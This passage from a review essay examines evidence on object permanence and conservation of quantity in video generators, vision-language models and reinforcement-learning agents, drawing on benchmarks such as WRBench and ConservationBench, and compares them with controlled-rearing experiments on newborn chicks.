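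To measure preservation and updating, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer yes-or-no questions about each video. LTX-Video passed 57.0% of the memory questions, HunyuanWorldPlay 55.6% and Stable Virtual Camera 29.6%. But LTX-Video ranked first largely because it barely moved the camera, so its memory was tested less. It scored 17.1 out of 100 for following the requested camera path, against 69.9 for HunyuanWorldPlay.

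Both benchmarks rely on vision-language models as judges, which is awkward because those models also have trouble with hidden objects. In MemoBench, people agreed with the answer key on 92.9% of a sample of questions, but they watched the reference clips, which contain none of the generators' mistakes. The evidence for WRBench is stronger. People compared pairs of generated videos, and on returned state they chose the opposite video from the automatic score in only 8 of 136 pairs.

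### One ball too many

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, avoided the problem by using human raters. They gave 14 models the first half of a short animation, usually 2.5 seconds long, and had them produce the rest. In one scene, three coloured balls roll into a tunnel and should come out in the same lanes. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball. In another, three cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable then makes a half turn. Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly but lifted the wrong cup, the one that was now at the front.

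Some of these mistakes do not show a failure to track the object. Half of the 14 models, including Gemini Omni Flash, are editing tools that repaint an existing clip frame by frame, so they are poorly suited to showing what happens after the clip ends.

The team also fine-tuned Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano on 1.5 million of these animations, which cover both permanence and solidity. The fine-tuned model ranked third overall and first among the four models that continue a clip from its last frame. Its Elo rating was 1,680, and the next best of those four had 1,457. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 78% of comparisons.

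The ranking is weaker evidence of a general concept than it seems. The test reused the 150 scene designs from training, with different details, and the 14 models did not include Cosmos3-Nano without the extra training. The fine-tuned model ranked first when a moving screen covered still objects but eighth when objects collided. The raters judged natural motion and agreement with the prompt as well as permanence, and a ranking does not measure how often even the best model was right.

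### What a generator can look back at

When a glass comes back into view, a video generator can use its prompt, any earlier frames still available to it, and general knowledge from training. Many generators make a long video in pieces, each based on a limited window of recent frames. If that window covers four seconds and the camera has been turned away from the glass for five, none of those frames shows the glass. Unless the program also supplies an older image, the generator has to generate a new glass that fits the rest of the scene.

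This cannot explain all the failures. Zhou and colleagues report that the videos last about four to six seconds in MemoBench and four to ten in WRBench. Many generators make clips that short in one pass, with the opening frames still available. Lu and colleagues blame training instead, because no published training objective specifically rewards the correct outcome of an unseen event.

A model with a longer window can still fail to retrieve information from earlier frames. Transformers that generate video find this information by comparing a query with stored keys, as language models do when they look up what a cup contains. Many of them rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the frame's position in the video, so the match depends on how far apart the frames are. According to *Addressable Memory for Video World Models*, retrieval becomes unreliable once a video runs longer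 than those in training, because the model has never learned to handle rotations for such distant frames. The model may then fail to retrieve information about the glass even though it is still stored. Compressing the stored keys by averaging them can also ruin them, since two copies of the same key rotated half a turn apart average to zero.

Designers can add an explicit memory, such as a 3D record of the scene or a system that retrieves old frames showing the same view. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which earlier frames to give one generator. Combining recent frames with older frames of the same view worked better on most measures of memory than using the whole history, and took less time.

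Such a memory mainly helps with return and preservation. Suppose the glass was 30% full when the camera turned away, and the tap adds 10% per second. After five seconds it should be 30 + 5 × 10 = 80% full, but the last stored frame still shows it at 30%. To draw the right level, the generator has to work out how much the glass filled while it was out of view.

Gen3C has this limitation. Its stored 3D scene helped it bring objects back more often than any other generator in WRBench, but its state score after return was 0.711 for events in which objects moved and only 0.559 for events in which they changed in place. Adding a component that simulates what happens off screen does not guarantee correct updating. LiveWorld has one, but it scored only 0.600 on returned state overall and sometimes brought back two copies of the same object.

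### When "not in view" becomes "not there"

A vision-language model may reason as if a hidden object had stopped existing, even though it does not have to draw the object. *SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 786 videos that people filmed with camera glasses as they moved around. About 100 of the 2,071 questions were about changes to a scene. For these, the team joined two clips of the same place, filmed before and after someone altered it.

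Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 66% of these questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 answered 63%. Two graduate students with unlimited time got 88.5%. Random guessing would give 28%, and GPT-5.2 got 38% without the video. There are too few questions to rank the top models reliably, but the gap between them and the students is too large to be chance. Developers have since released successors to these models.

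In the errors that Li and colleagues examined, the models' answers often treated an object as absent earlier because the camera had not shown it. That inference is sometimes reasonable. If the first clip shows an empty table and the second shows a mug on it, someone probably put the mug there, but if the first clip never shows the table, the mug may have been there all along. The models seem to have confused these cases. The team gives examples of the error but not its frequency, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the gap it explains. A fair test would pair the same second clip with two versions of the first, one that shows the empty table and one that leaves the table out of view.

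*Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering* (Thompson, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer to isolating the causes. It uses artificial scenes viewed by a moving observer and varies four things independently: the number of objects, whether some are duplicates, the length of the route and the change of viewpoint. Duplicates matter because a model can find "the red mug" by its description if there is only one, but has to track location if there are two. Leading models' accuracy fell sharply as the scenes became harder, while people's stayed close to perfect.

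Thompson also distinguishes between questions answerable from one well-chosen frame and questions that require keeping track of information over a long recording. A leading model did well on the first kind and very badly on the second, but it did much better on the second when it had to build and consult an explicit record of places and objects. This is good evidence that the model could recognise the relevant facts but had trouble keeping them up to date without a record. Models also make this kind of state-tracking error in text.

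Joined clips and artificial scenes are limited because they don't show people losing sight of objects as they do in everyday life. *Long Time No See* (2026) introduces BEYOND3D, a benchmark made from unscripted video in which the person wearing the camera moves an object that then goes out of view.

### Searching for a reward

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated arena for reinforcement-learning agents, with 300 tasks, each in three versions, based on experiments with animals. The researchers trained two kinds of agent in it, PPO and Dreamer-v3, on 64×64-pixel images. PPO learns from experience which actions lead to reward. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. Training took 25 million steps over 11 stages of increasing difficulty.

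The tasks on object permanence and working memory were hard for all the agents and for children aged 6 to 10. Children of that age have understood for years that hidden things still exist, so their mistakes must have had other causes, such as forgetting where the object was or losing their way. An agent's mistakes could have the same causes.

Researchers can check whether an agent's success or failure reflects object permanence by using control tasks that require the same skills but hide nothing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) draws on O-PIAAGETS, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that require object permanence and more than 250,000 that do not. If an agent cannot get around a wall to reach a visible reward, its failure to reach a hidden one is not evidence about object permanence. Controls can also reveal when an agent succeeds through habit.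 An agent that always turns left will find every reward hidden on the left, but it will also turn left when the reward is visible on the right.

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares PPO and Dreamer-v3 with children, agents that moved at random and agents that followed simple hand-written rules, using three permanence tasks and a range of controls. The children did well on all the tasks. PPO and Dreamer-v3 had mixed results, and their pattern of success across the permanence and control tasks gave no good evidence of a robust understanding of object permanence.

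The controls make this result more convincing than a low score alone would be, but it covers only two algorithms. Both learned in a simulated arena from small images, whereas the children had years of experience with real objects. Unless its designers add a memory, PPO also chooses each action from the current image alone, so it cannot distinguish a wall with a reward behind it from a wall with nothing behind it, however well it has learned to search.

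### Games that presuppose objects

Newer agents built on language models have taken a broader test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that agents must discover the goals and rules by exploring. It lists object permanence among the basic knowledge that the ARC tests assume, along with simple geometry, a sense of number and the idea that others act towards goals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that children usually acquire this knowledge before the age of four.

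Scores have risen quickly. People can solve all of the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%. The foundation's paper first listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the top model, at 0.37%, and a revised version in April listed Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. In September 2026 the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% on another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

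These scores do not measure object permanence. A player who knows that a hidden key still exists can lose because they never work out that the key opens the door. An agent can also win without remembering a hidden object if everything in the game stays on screen. The scores therefore don't show whether the models that scored low in March lacked object permanence, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which scored high in September, has it.

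The difference between the two harnesses suggests that keeping a good record of the game matters a great deal, but that record may cover rules and failed plans as much as hidden objects. To isolate object permanence, a designer could make two versions of each game with the same rules, goal and route to victory, and cover an important object in only one of them. If an agent that already knew the rules won when the object was visible and lost when it was covered, the loss would be due to hiding the object.

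## Conservation of quantity in vision-language models

In a conservation task, a model must judge whether a quantity has changed, even though nothing need be hidden. When someone pours water from one glass into another, for example, the model can see the water the whole time, but the new water level can mislead it. An early test seemed to show that the best vision-language models understood conservation. A later test, by some of the same researchers, added controls in which the quantity really changes, and the results suggested that much of the earlier success came from a habit of answering "the same".

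### GPT-4o and the denser row

*Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConserveBench, an early test with 365 tasks. In the transformation tasks, a model received three pictures in order, with a prompt explaining that they formed one continuous process. For example, the first picture showed a tall glass of coloured water beside an empty short one, the second showed a hand pouring, and the third showed the water in the short glass. In the other tasks, the model had to compare two numbers or lengths in a single picture that resembled the last of the three, such as a picture of two rows of objects with one row more spread out.

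The team tested three OpenAI models and two open ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 97.44% of the transformation tasks right (probably 38 of 39) but only 31.22% of the single-picture tasks. On the 95 single pictures of rows, it got 21 right (22.11%). No model scored above 38% overall, so the transformation tasks can have made up at most about a tenth of the set.

GPT-4o's mistakes with the rows were also the reverse of a young child's. In all 74 errors, it chose the shorter row, in which the objects were closer together. The team suggests it followed a rule of "dense equals more". They had not yet given the same pictures to people.

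Luo and colleagues concluded that the models understood that operations such as pouring are reversible but did not understand quantity. This combination is odd but possible, because someone who cannot count can still know that spreading coins out doesn't change how many there are. That person would have to rely on this knowledge more than someone who can count.

However, "the same" was the right answer in every transformation task, as in the naughty-teddy experiment. ConserveBench therefore could not distinguish models that understood conservation from models that answered "the same" by default or had memorized psychology textbooks.

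### Leaving some of the water behind

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced the later test, ConservationBench, in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. They filmed 192 conservation videos and paired each with a non-conserving control that used the same objects and setting.

| Quantity | Conservation video | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The experimenter spreads out one of two equal rows of coins | The experimenter also adds a coin to that row |
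| Length | The experimenter moves one of two equal straws | The straw is extendable, and its length changes too |
| Volume | The experimenter pours liquid into a glass of another shape | A good part of the liquid stays in the old glass |
| Size | The experimenter reshapes a lump of playdough | Some of the playdough stays in the experimenter's hand |

Each quantity has 48 versions of the task, which differ in details irrelevant to conservation. The rows start with three to eight coins. The experimenter slides some straws, rotates others and turns others upright. The liquids come in eight colours, and the experimenter pours them from tall glasses into short ones or from short into tall.

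The models received 3, 5, 7, 9 or 16 still frames from each video and chose among three answers. The wording of the question and the method of choosing frames also varied, which made 60 combinations and 23,040 questions in all.

The pairs reveal both a default answer of "the same" and the child's mistake of judging number by length. The number controls alone would not reveal the second error, because the extra coin always goes into the row that the experimenter spreads out. A system that judges by length therefore gets every number control right but the other item in each pair wrong.

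People who saw the same frames and options answered a sample of 864 questions. They got 98.35% right, and their strict pairwise accuracy was 96.72%. The frames therefore contained enough information to answer the questions.

### A high score without watching the video

Average accuracy ranged from 20% to 69% across the 112 models. The table shows the five best models and three others with instructive scores.

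| | Conservation | Controls | Average | Strict pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.55% | 98.15% | 98.35% | 96.72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.33% | 43.88% | 69.11% | 41.20% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 82.99% | 46.42% | 64.71% | 38.22% |
| GPT-5 | 91.48% | 35.82% | 63.65% | 33.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.43% | 45.39% | 60.41% | 37.23% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 64.57% | 52.06% | 58.31% | 31.15% |
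| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96.39% | 2.46% | 49.42% | 1.60% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.33% | 32.85% | 33.09% | 0.00% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus | 0.71% | 51.53% | 26.12% | 0.28% |

InternVL3.5-1B-MPO, with about a billion parameters, scored highest on the conservation videos. On a test like ConserveBench's transformation tasks, it would have looked almost as good as an adult. But it scored only 2.46% on the controls, which shows that it answered "the same" almost regardless of what happened. LLaVA's scores resemble random guessing, but it got no pairs right, whereas guessing would get about one in nine, perhaps because it always picked the option in the same position on the list.

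Across all the models, accuracy on the conservation videos and accuracy on the controls had a correlation of −0.510, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Such a correlation can arise even if no model uses the video. A model that ignores the frames and answers "the same" with a fixed probability s will score s on the conservation videos. On the controls, it will give one of the other two answers with probability 1 − s, and about half of those answers will be right, so it will score roughly (1 − s)/2. Among models that differ only in s, those with a higher s will therefore do better on the conservation videos and worse on the controls.

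Some of the models fall almost exactly on that line. The formula predicts a control score of 49.6% for InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus, which scored 51.53%, and 1.8% for InternVL3.5-1B-MPO, which scored 2.46%. But it predicts 2.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 43.88%. Gemini answered "the same" for 94% of the conservation videos and at most 56% of the controls, so it must have been using what the frames showed, though it missed more than half of the changes.

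Luo and colleagues judge the best models more harshly than their own figures justify. They report that 82 of the 112 models had a strict pairwise accuracy below 10% and that only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded chance, which they put at 33.3%. That is the chance of guessing one question correctly. The chance of guessing both questions in a pair correctly is 11.1%, and 27 models exceeded it. GPT-5 fell just short of 33.3% but got about three times as many pairs right as guessing would. The 82 models scored below chance by either measure.

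### What the models answer when there is nothing to see

To find out why the models tend to answer "the same," the team reran 62 of them with the questions unchanged, first with seven blank white images and then with no images. An unbiased model would choose each of the three answers about equally often.

With blank images, the answer was "the same" in 85.7% of cases in the "same" group, 71.5% in the "more" group and 75.4% in the "less" group. The paper is inconsistent about whether it grouped cases by the correct answer for the original video or by the model's earlier answer. This makes little difference to the main result, because "the same" accounts for at least 71.5% of the answers in every group. With text alone, the corresponding figures were 73.7%, 69.1% and 68.2%.

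On the real conservation videos, these models correctly answered "the same" only about 60% of the time, which is worse than they did on those questions without the videos. Luo and colleagues infer that the question's wording strongly biases the models towards "the same", and that the video weakens this bias without helping them understand the event.

The bias is well established, but its cause is less clear. In the paper's sample question, "Yes, they are the same" is the only option that begins with "Yes", so a tendency to agree with the question would produce the same answer as a tendency to treat quantities as unchanged. Asking whether the two rows are different would distinguish these explanations, because a tendency to agree would then favor the answer that they are different.

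"The same" is also a fairly sensible answer when the images are blank, since neither contains any coins. This may be why the models chose it more often with blank images than with no images.

To check whether the models answered "the same" only because the test forced them to choose, the team repeated both experiments on ten models with "I don't know" as a fourth option. Models that did better on the conservation videos still tended to do better without the video, where "the same" counted as correct (r = 0.591 with blank images and 0.362 with text alone). But these correlations do not show how often the models chose "I don't know". The reported p-values, below 0.0001, are also impossible for ten independent models. With ten models, r = 0.362 would give a p-value of about 0.3, so the calculation probably treated several results from each model as independent.

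### More frames and more explanation

Showing the models more frames did not reliably improve their performance, which suggests that their errors were not simply due to seeing too little of the video. For number and length, the number of frames made no significant difference (p = 0.416). For volume and playdough, the only reliable difference was that the models did better with seven frames than with nine. On these two tasks, they also did worse with frames chosen by people or by a program that looks for relevant moments than with frames taken at regular intervals.

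These results are weaker evidence against the models than they first seem. Every set of frames includes the first and the last, and the last is often enough to reveal the change, such as the extra coin in the row or the water left in the old glass. More frames would not help a person much either. The results do rule out the explanation that the models failed only because three frames were too few.

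Rewording the question did little to improve the models' performance. On the number and length tasks, telling a model that the images showed a continuous process helped slightly compared with a plain question (p = 0.019), while asking it to describe the events before answering made it do worse. On the volume and playdough tasks, the wording had no significant effect. Among the 15 best models, neither the wording nor the number of frames mattered.

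The team also gave 12 models a definition of conservation before each question. The models then scored between 68.1% (volume) and 86.3% (number) on the conservation videos, but between 1.4% and 12.8% on the controls. The team takes this as evidence that the models had not simply misunderstood the task. But the definition framed each question as one about quantities that stay the same under transformation, which strongly suggests the right answer to a conservation item and the wrong answer to a control. A fairer hint would be that the quantity may or may not have changed.

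### A mixed picture on size

Luo and colleagues conclude that conservation does not emerge as models grow. Model size explained only 1.9% of the variation in accuracy on the conservation videos, but 23.9% on the controls, where larger models did better. They interpret the improvement on the controls as a sign that larger models are more biased towards saying that the quantity changed.

If that were all, accuracy on the conservation videos should have fallen as accuracy on the controls rose. It hardly changed, so larger models seem to have become somewhat better at telling the two apart. Their strict pairwise accuracy points the same way:

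| Family | 2–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–38 billion | 72–78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.89% | 7.39% | 16.66% | 17.32% |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 5.62% | 8.59% | 31.15% | – |
| InternVL2.5 | 10.89% | 5.82% | 19.12% | 19.27% |
| InternVL3-Instruct | 1.50% | 7.97% | 29.74% | 15.14% |

In all four families, the models with 32 to 38 billion parameters beat the smaller ones by a wide margin. Models above that size did little or no better, and the largest InternVL3 model got only half as many pairs right as the next largest. Qwen3-VL did much better than Qwen2.5-VL at about the same size, so newer training may matter as much as more parameters.

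The leading models in the results table date from 2025 and now have successors. A search in October 2026 found no ConservationBench scores for these successors and no published reply to the paper, so it is unknown whether the improvement has continued.

### Attention to the first frame

Luo and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to see what happens inside a model that makes the typical mistake. They first measured its confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of its two most likely answers. On the controls, it was more confident when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it correctly reported a change. The wrong answers therefore do not look like guesses the model makes when its confidence is low.

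They then measured how the model distributed its attention over the seven frames as it chose an answer. When it wrongly answered "the same", it attended more to the first frame and less to the later ones than when it was right. The difference was greatest in layers 20 to 27, near the output. Other kinds of mistake did not show this pattern.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the model stays anchored to the starting picture, where the two quantities are equal, and fails to update how it represents them. The video generators that brought objects back into view in their old state had a similar problem. But the model's attention to the first frame may be a result of its answer as well as a cause. If the question has already pushed the model towards "the same", it may attend to the first frame because the quantities there are equal.

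Researchers could test which comes first by blocking the model's attention to the first frame and checking whether it then detects the extra coin, which is visible in the last frame. If it still answered "the same", anchoring would not be the cause. The paper describes its analysis as preliminary and leaves causal tests for later work. The model it examined got only 7.39% of the pairs right, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 may fail for other reasons.

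### Bad eyesight or no concept

Three explanations fit at least some of these results. The models may have no concept of conservation and answer "the same" by default. They may understand conservation in words but be unable to apply it to what they see. Or they may understand it but count badly and miss details of the video.

The last of these is hard to dismiss on the scores alone. An observer who understands conservation perfectly but has bad eyesight might notice the change in only 44% of the controls. If she answers "the same" whenever she sees nothing added or removed, as anyone who understands conservation should, she scores 100% on the conservation videos, 44% on the controls and 44% on the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores of 94%, 44% and 41%. But a system with no concept of conservation could also get those scores by saying "the same" unless it detects an obvious difference,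 so they cannot settle whether Gemini understood conservation.

Among the other models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct was wrong about more than a third of the conservation videos, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a quarter. Poor perception does not explain these errors well. Nobody adds or removes anything in those videos, so a model that understood conservation would still answer correctly if it missed a few details. Apart from any answers that the scoring program could not interpret and counted as wrong, these models seem to have mistaken a change of shape for a change of amount.

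The models do have trouble counting. ConserveBench found this in GPT-4o, and *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that newer vision-language models, like young children, can estimate numbers reasonably well but cannot reliably count objects one by one. The models' answers did not always match the tags they had given the objects, and they did not routinely check their counts. An estimate might be enough to distinguish four coins from three, but it is less likely to distinguish nine from eight. If counting were the main problem, accuracy on the number controls should fall as the rows get longer, and ConservationBench includes the rows needed to check this.

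Poor counting cannot be the whole problem, though. The 12 models given the definition got only 1.4% of the number controls right, whereas random guessing among the three answers would get a third right. Their preference for "the same" outweighed whatever they could see.

In the main text, Luo and colleagues favour the second explanation, saying that the models have the knowledge but cannot extract and maintain the necessary information from the video. The experiments with blank images and with text alone are not good evidence that the models have this knowledge. The sample question is only whether the final image shows equal numbers of coins, with no mention of spreading or pouring. A model that answers "the same" without knowing what happened to the coins is not applying a principle of conservation.

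The team also ran a better test, in which 12 models answered using only a detailed caption of each video. Another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the captions, and human reviewers checked them.

| From captions alone | Conservation | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Number | about 78% | about 6% |
| Length | about 85% | about 11% |
| Volume | 1.4% | 79.8% |
| Size | 4.4% | 68.4% |

Given only captions, the models still preferred "the same" for number and length but almost never chose it for volume and playdough. The reversal also occurred when the video was added to the captions. Models that understood conservation in words should have been able to handle a written description of someone pouring water. The appendix therefore concludes that the problem is in physical reasoning and not only in vision, which contradicts the emphasis of the main text.

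The captions may have caused some of the errors. The model that wrote them had scored only 21.98% on the controls, so it may have failed to mention the water left in the old glass. If a caption does not say whether all the water went into the new glass, the right answer is uncertain. But incomplete captions would explain errors on both kinds of video better than they would explain a score of 1.4% on the simple case, where someone pours water and nothing else happens. High scores on the volume controls mean little by themselves, because the amount always goes down in them and a model could succeed by always answering "less".

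One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's written answers shows that a model can identify the decisive fact and still not use it. In a volume control task, Claude observed that both glasses contained liquid at the end and suggested that the original liquid had been divided between them. If so, the second glass held less than the first did at the start. Claude had perceived enough to answer correctly, but it compared the levels instead, judged them to be about equal and answered "the same". This is only one example, and a model's written explanation need not reflect how it reached its answer.

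Other benchmarks also suggest that vision-language models can see a scene correctly but fail to reason about changes to it. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested whether models could read a picture, read the same picture turned upside down, and work out from the upright picture what the upside-down one would show. Many could read both pictures but could not predict the upside-down one from the upright one. In *QuantiPhy* (2026), Li, Xiang and colleagues asked models for numerical answers about the physics of more than 3,300 video-and-text items, and found that they relied more on memorised knowledge of the world than on the videos and text they were given. This closely resembles answering "the same" without regard to the video, though neither benchmark tests conservation.

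A similar three-part design would help with conservation. For each control, researchers could ask whether any water remains in the old glass, then whether the amount in the new glass has changed. A wrong answer to the first question would suggest that the model failed to see the leftover water, while a right answer to the first and a wrong answer to the second, as in Claude's case, would suggest a reasoning error. A third version could state in writing that some water stayed behind, so that the model does not have to rely on vision. There is good evidence that most of the 112 models did not apply a stable concept of conservation to these videos. It is still unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which seldom went wrong when nothing had changed, did so.

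### Whether more training would help

Luo and colleagues also write that fine-tuning, extra training in reasoning, or even training on items like those in the benchmark is unlikely to solve the problem, but they did not test this. They argue that conservation is visually obvious and should not need special training. That may be a reason to be disappointed in models that need such training, but it is not evidence that the training would fail. Luo and colleagues expect more from networks that learn to predict how the state of a scene changes.

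They came closest to testing this by running Cosmos Reason, an Nvidia model with extra training in physical common sense and in reasoning for robots. It got 0.3% of the number controls right, 4.5% of the length controls, 22.9% of the volume controls and 10.8% of the playdough controls. General training in physics did not remove the bias, but Nvidia had not trained the model on pairs of conserving and non-conserving events.

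The full list of scores gives mixed evidence on whether training in reasoning helps. The four VLAA-Thinker models, which are Qwen models with such training, all beat the originals on strict pairwise accuracy. The largest gain was from 2.89% to 9.13%, still below chance. However, the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL did worse than the ordinary "Instruct" versions at every size, with 20.23% against 31.15% for the largest. Some of that gap may come from answers the scoring program could not interpret.

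Work on other physical tasks gives more reason for doubt. In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), models fine-tuned to judge whether towers of blocks would stand could not transfer what they had learned to causal questions about pyramids of similar blocks. Training on the pyramids did not help with the towers either, although a question about a three-block pyramid required judging whether a two-block tower would stand.

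Fine-tuned models can also learn how researchers made the impossible scenes instead of what is wrong with them. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) trained a version of LLaVA to recognise several kinds of physical violation in a set of 5,500 images. When the researchers produced the violations by a different method, the model's macro-F1 score fell from 64.0% to 40.8%. (Macro-F1 combines missed violations and false alarms, and weights each kind of violation equally.) The model had learned something useful, but much of it depended on the original method.

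A model trained on ConservationBench could get every pair right without any general idea of conservation. It could learn that liquid in the old glass means "less", or that an unusually long straw has been extended. A convincing experiment would train a model on coins and straws, then test it on water and playdough. It would also change the controls, for example by spreading out a row and taking a coin away. The longer row would then have fewer coins, so a model that had learned to look for an extra coin in the longer row would get the answer wrong.

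## Whether object concepts must be built in or can be learned

If a network learned conservation from coins and straws, it would have got the idea from examples. Supporters of core knowledge doubt that examples alone can teach the more basic idea that objects persist. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Newborn animals show object permanence before they have had the experience that could teach it.
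2. General-purpose learners that get this experience do not acquire object permanence.
3. Therefore object permanence has to be built in.

A newborn animal that searched for a hidden object without ever having seen one hidden would show that evolution built something in, but not that object concepts must be built in. A single network that clearly learned such concepts from experience would refute that general claim. Only failures to learn them could support it, and any failure might instead be due to bad design or too little data.

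"Built in" is also ambiguous. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innate content, such as the concept of an object, from innate learning machinery, such as a network's architecture and learning rule. A newborn could have this machinery without having the concept of an object.

### Chicks that had never seen anything hidden

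Human infants are poor subjects for this question because they have spent months watching things disappear behind other things before researchers can test them. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that are mobile soon after birth, notes that the evidence from infants fits both early learning and unlearned abilities. Chicks can walk on their first day, and they imprint on the first conspicuous object they see, becoming attached to it and trying to stay near it. A researcher can therefore hide that object and watch where the chicks go.

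Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, controlled everything the chicks saw. They hatched eight chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move them to separate chambers with a monitor at each end. For four days, the only object each chick saw was a red, three-lobed shape moving around an empty virtual room, and nothing ever passed in front of it. The food was loose grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape and does not behave like an object.

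Tests began on the fifth day. When the chick walked over to its object, two virtual screens rose from the floor, one on each side. In the easier test, the object moved behind one of them. In the harder test, one screen slid over the object and carried it back to the side, so the chick never saw the object itself move. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera recorded which screen the chick stood near.

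In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time at the correct screen in the easier test, and seven did so in the harder one. Their preference was weak in the second minute. The harder test resembles Piaget's matchbox task, which children pass only as older toddlers.

The chicks could have passed with simpler rules, though. They could pass the easier test by going to where the object was last visible, and the harder one by going to whichever screen moved last. A useful control would be to hide the object behind the left screen, then slide the right screen to the middle and back. A chick attracted by movement would go right, while one keeping track of the object would stay on the left. The scores also average over about 1,350 trials per chick across six days, so they do not show how a chick responded the first time it encountered a hidden object.

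Chicks do not pass every test of this kind either. *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, reports that they have more trouble predicting where a ball has stopped from the direction it was moving before it disappeared.

### A world where objects teleport

In the second experiment, Wood and colleagues tested what happens when a chick's experience contradicts object permanence. They raised four chicks in a natural world, where the object went behind one of two screens and was still there when the screens dropped, and four in an unnatural world, where the object always turned up behind the opposite screen. Both worlds were equally predictable. Over four days, the monitors showed each chick thousands of these events, with a delay of 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds before the screens dropped.

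In the tests that followed, the screens never dropped, so the chicks got no further evidence either way. Chicks from both worlds spent more time near the screen that the object had gone behind (p = 0.02 for the natural world and p = 0.03 for the unnatural one). All eight did so in the first minute. The result for each chick is reliable because it comes from about 1,660 trials. The claim that the two groups behaved almost identically is weaker, because four chicks per group are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

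A little arithmetic shows why the result is surprising for a learner. Suppose a learner starts out as confident as if it had already seen N objects stay behind their screens, and that it gives every event equal weight. After n teleports, it will expect the natural outcome with this probability:

N / (N + n)

With invented values of 100 for N and 3,000 for n, the probability of the natural outcome is about 3%. N would have to be greater than 3,000 for the natural outcome to remain more likely. So either the chicks started with an expectation worth thousands of observations, or the part of the brain that guided them was not learning from these events at all. The calculation assumes that the chicks watched everything the monitors showed, but they must have slept through some of it over the four days.

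A neural network would probably learn the teleporting rule, because an object that always reappears on the other side is easy to predict. But the network would need enough memory to connect the disappearance with the return. V-JEPA's training clips are too short to make that connection at three of the four delays, so it could fail to learn the rule even if it had no expectation that objects persist.

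Chicks raised in the unnatural world kept going to the wrong screen, even though the object there really was behind the other one. Their behaviour was stable in the sense that this contrary evidence did not change it. That invariance is not enough for a stable concept, because their response showed no sign of sensitivity.

Steven Byrnes's blog post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024) suggests an explanation in which the chicks need no concept. The optic tectum, a part of the midbrain called the superior colliculus in mammals, contains a map of the visual field and helps direct an animal's eyes and head. Byrnes proposes that this map also records where something worth approaching might be, updates the record with new visual evidence, and shifts it as the scene moves. When an object disappears behind a screen, the record would stay where it was. Evolution would have shaped this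 procedure for a world in which things do not teleport, and the procedure itself would involve no learning.

Byrnes calls this a hunch and has no idea whether thousands of examples over four days count as many or few. The proposal fits the teleporting experiment well, and it also fits the harder test in the first experiment if the record moves with the screen. If Byrnes is right, the chicks' behavior is good evidence of a reliable built-in habit of searching, but much weaker evidence of a built-in concept.

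### What the chicks had already experienced

Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019), in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, also found that chicks could develop object permanence without seeing anything hidden. But chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place did not develop it, so chicks seem to need experience of objects moving smoothly.

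Chicks raised with objects that move unevenly also have trouble with simple tests of colour and shape recognition, so they may instead have searched badly because they had never learned to recognise the object they were looking for.

Chicks may also learn before they hatch. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the developing retina. Wood and colleagues point out that these waves, like objects, have boundaries, hold together and move along continuous paths. They speculate that the brain learns from the waves during a critical period, after which contrary experience has little effect. If so, the expectation would be present at hatching and hard to change even though the chick had learned it.

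In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested how much structure retinal waves could provide. They trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, using settings based on chicks. Training rewarded a network for giving similar representations to images within the same 300 milliseconds and different representations to images further apart in time. The early layers became sensitive to the orientation of edges, the later layers began to group objects by shape instead of colour, and units in later layers drew on larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features, which the untrained networks lacked.

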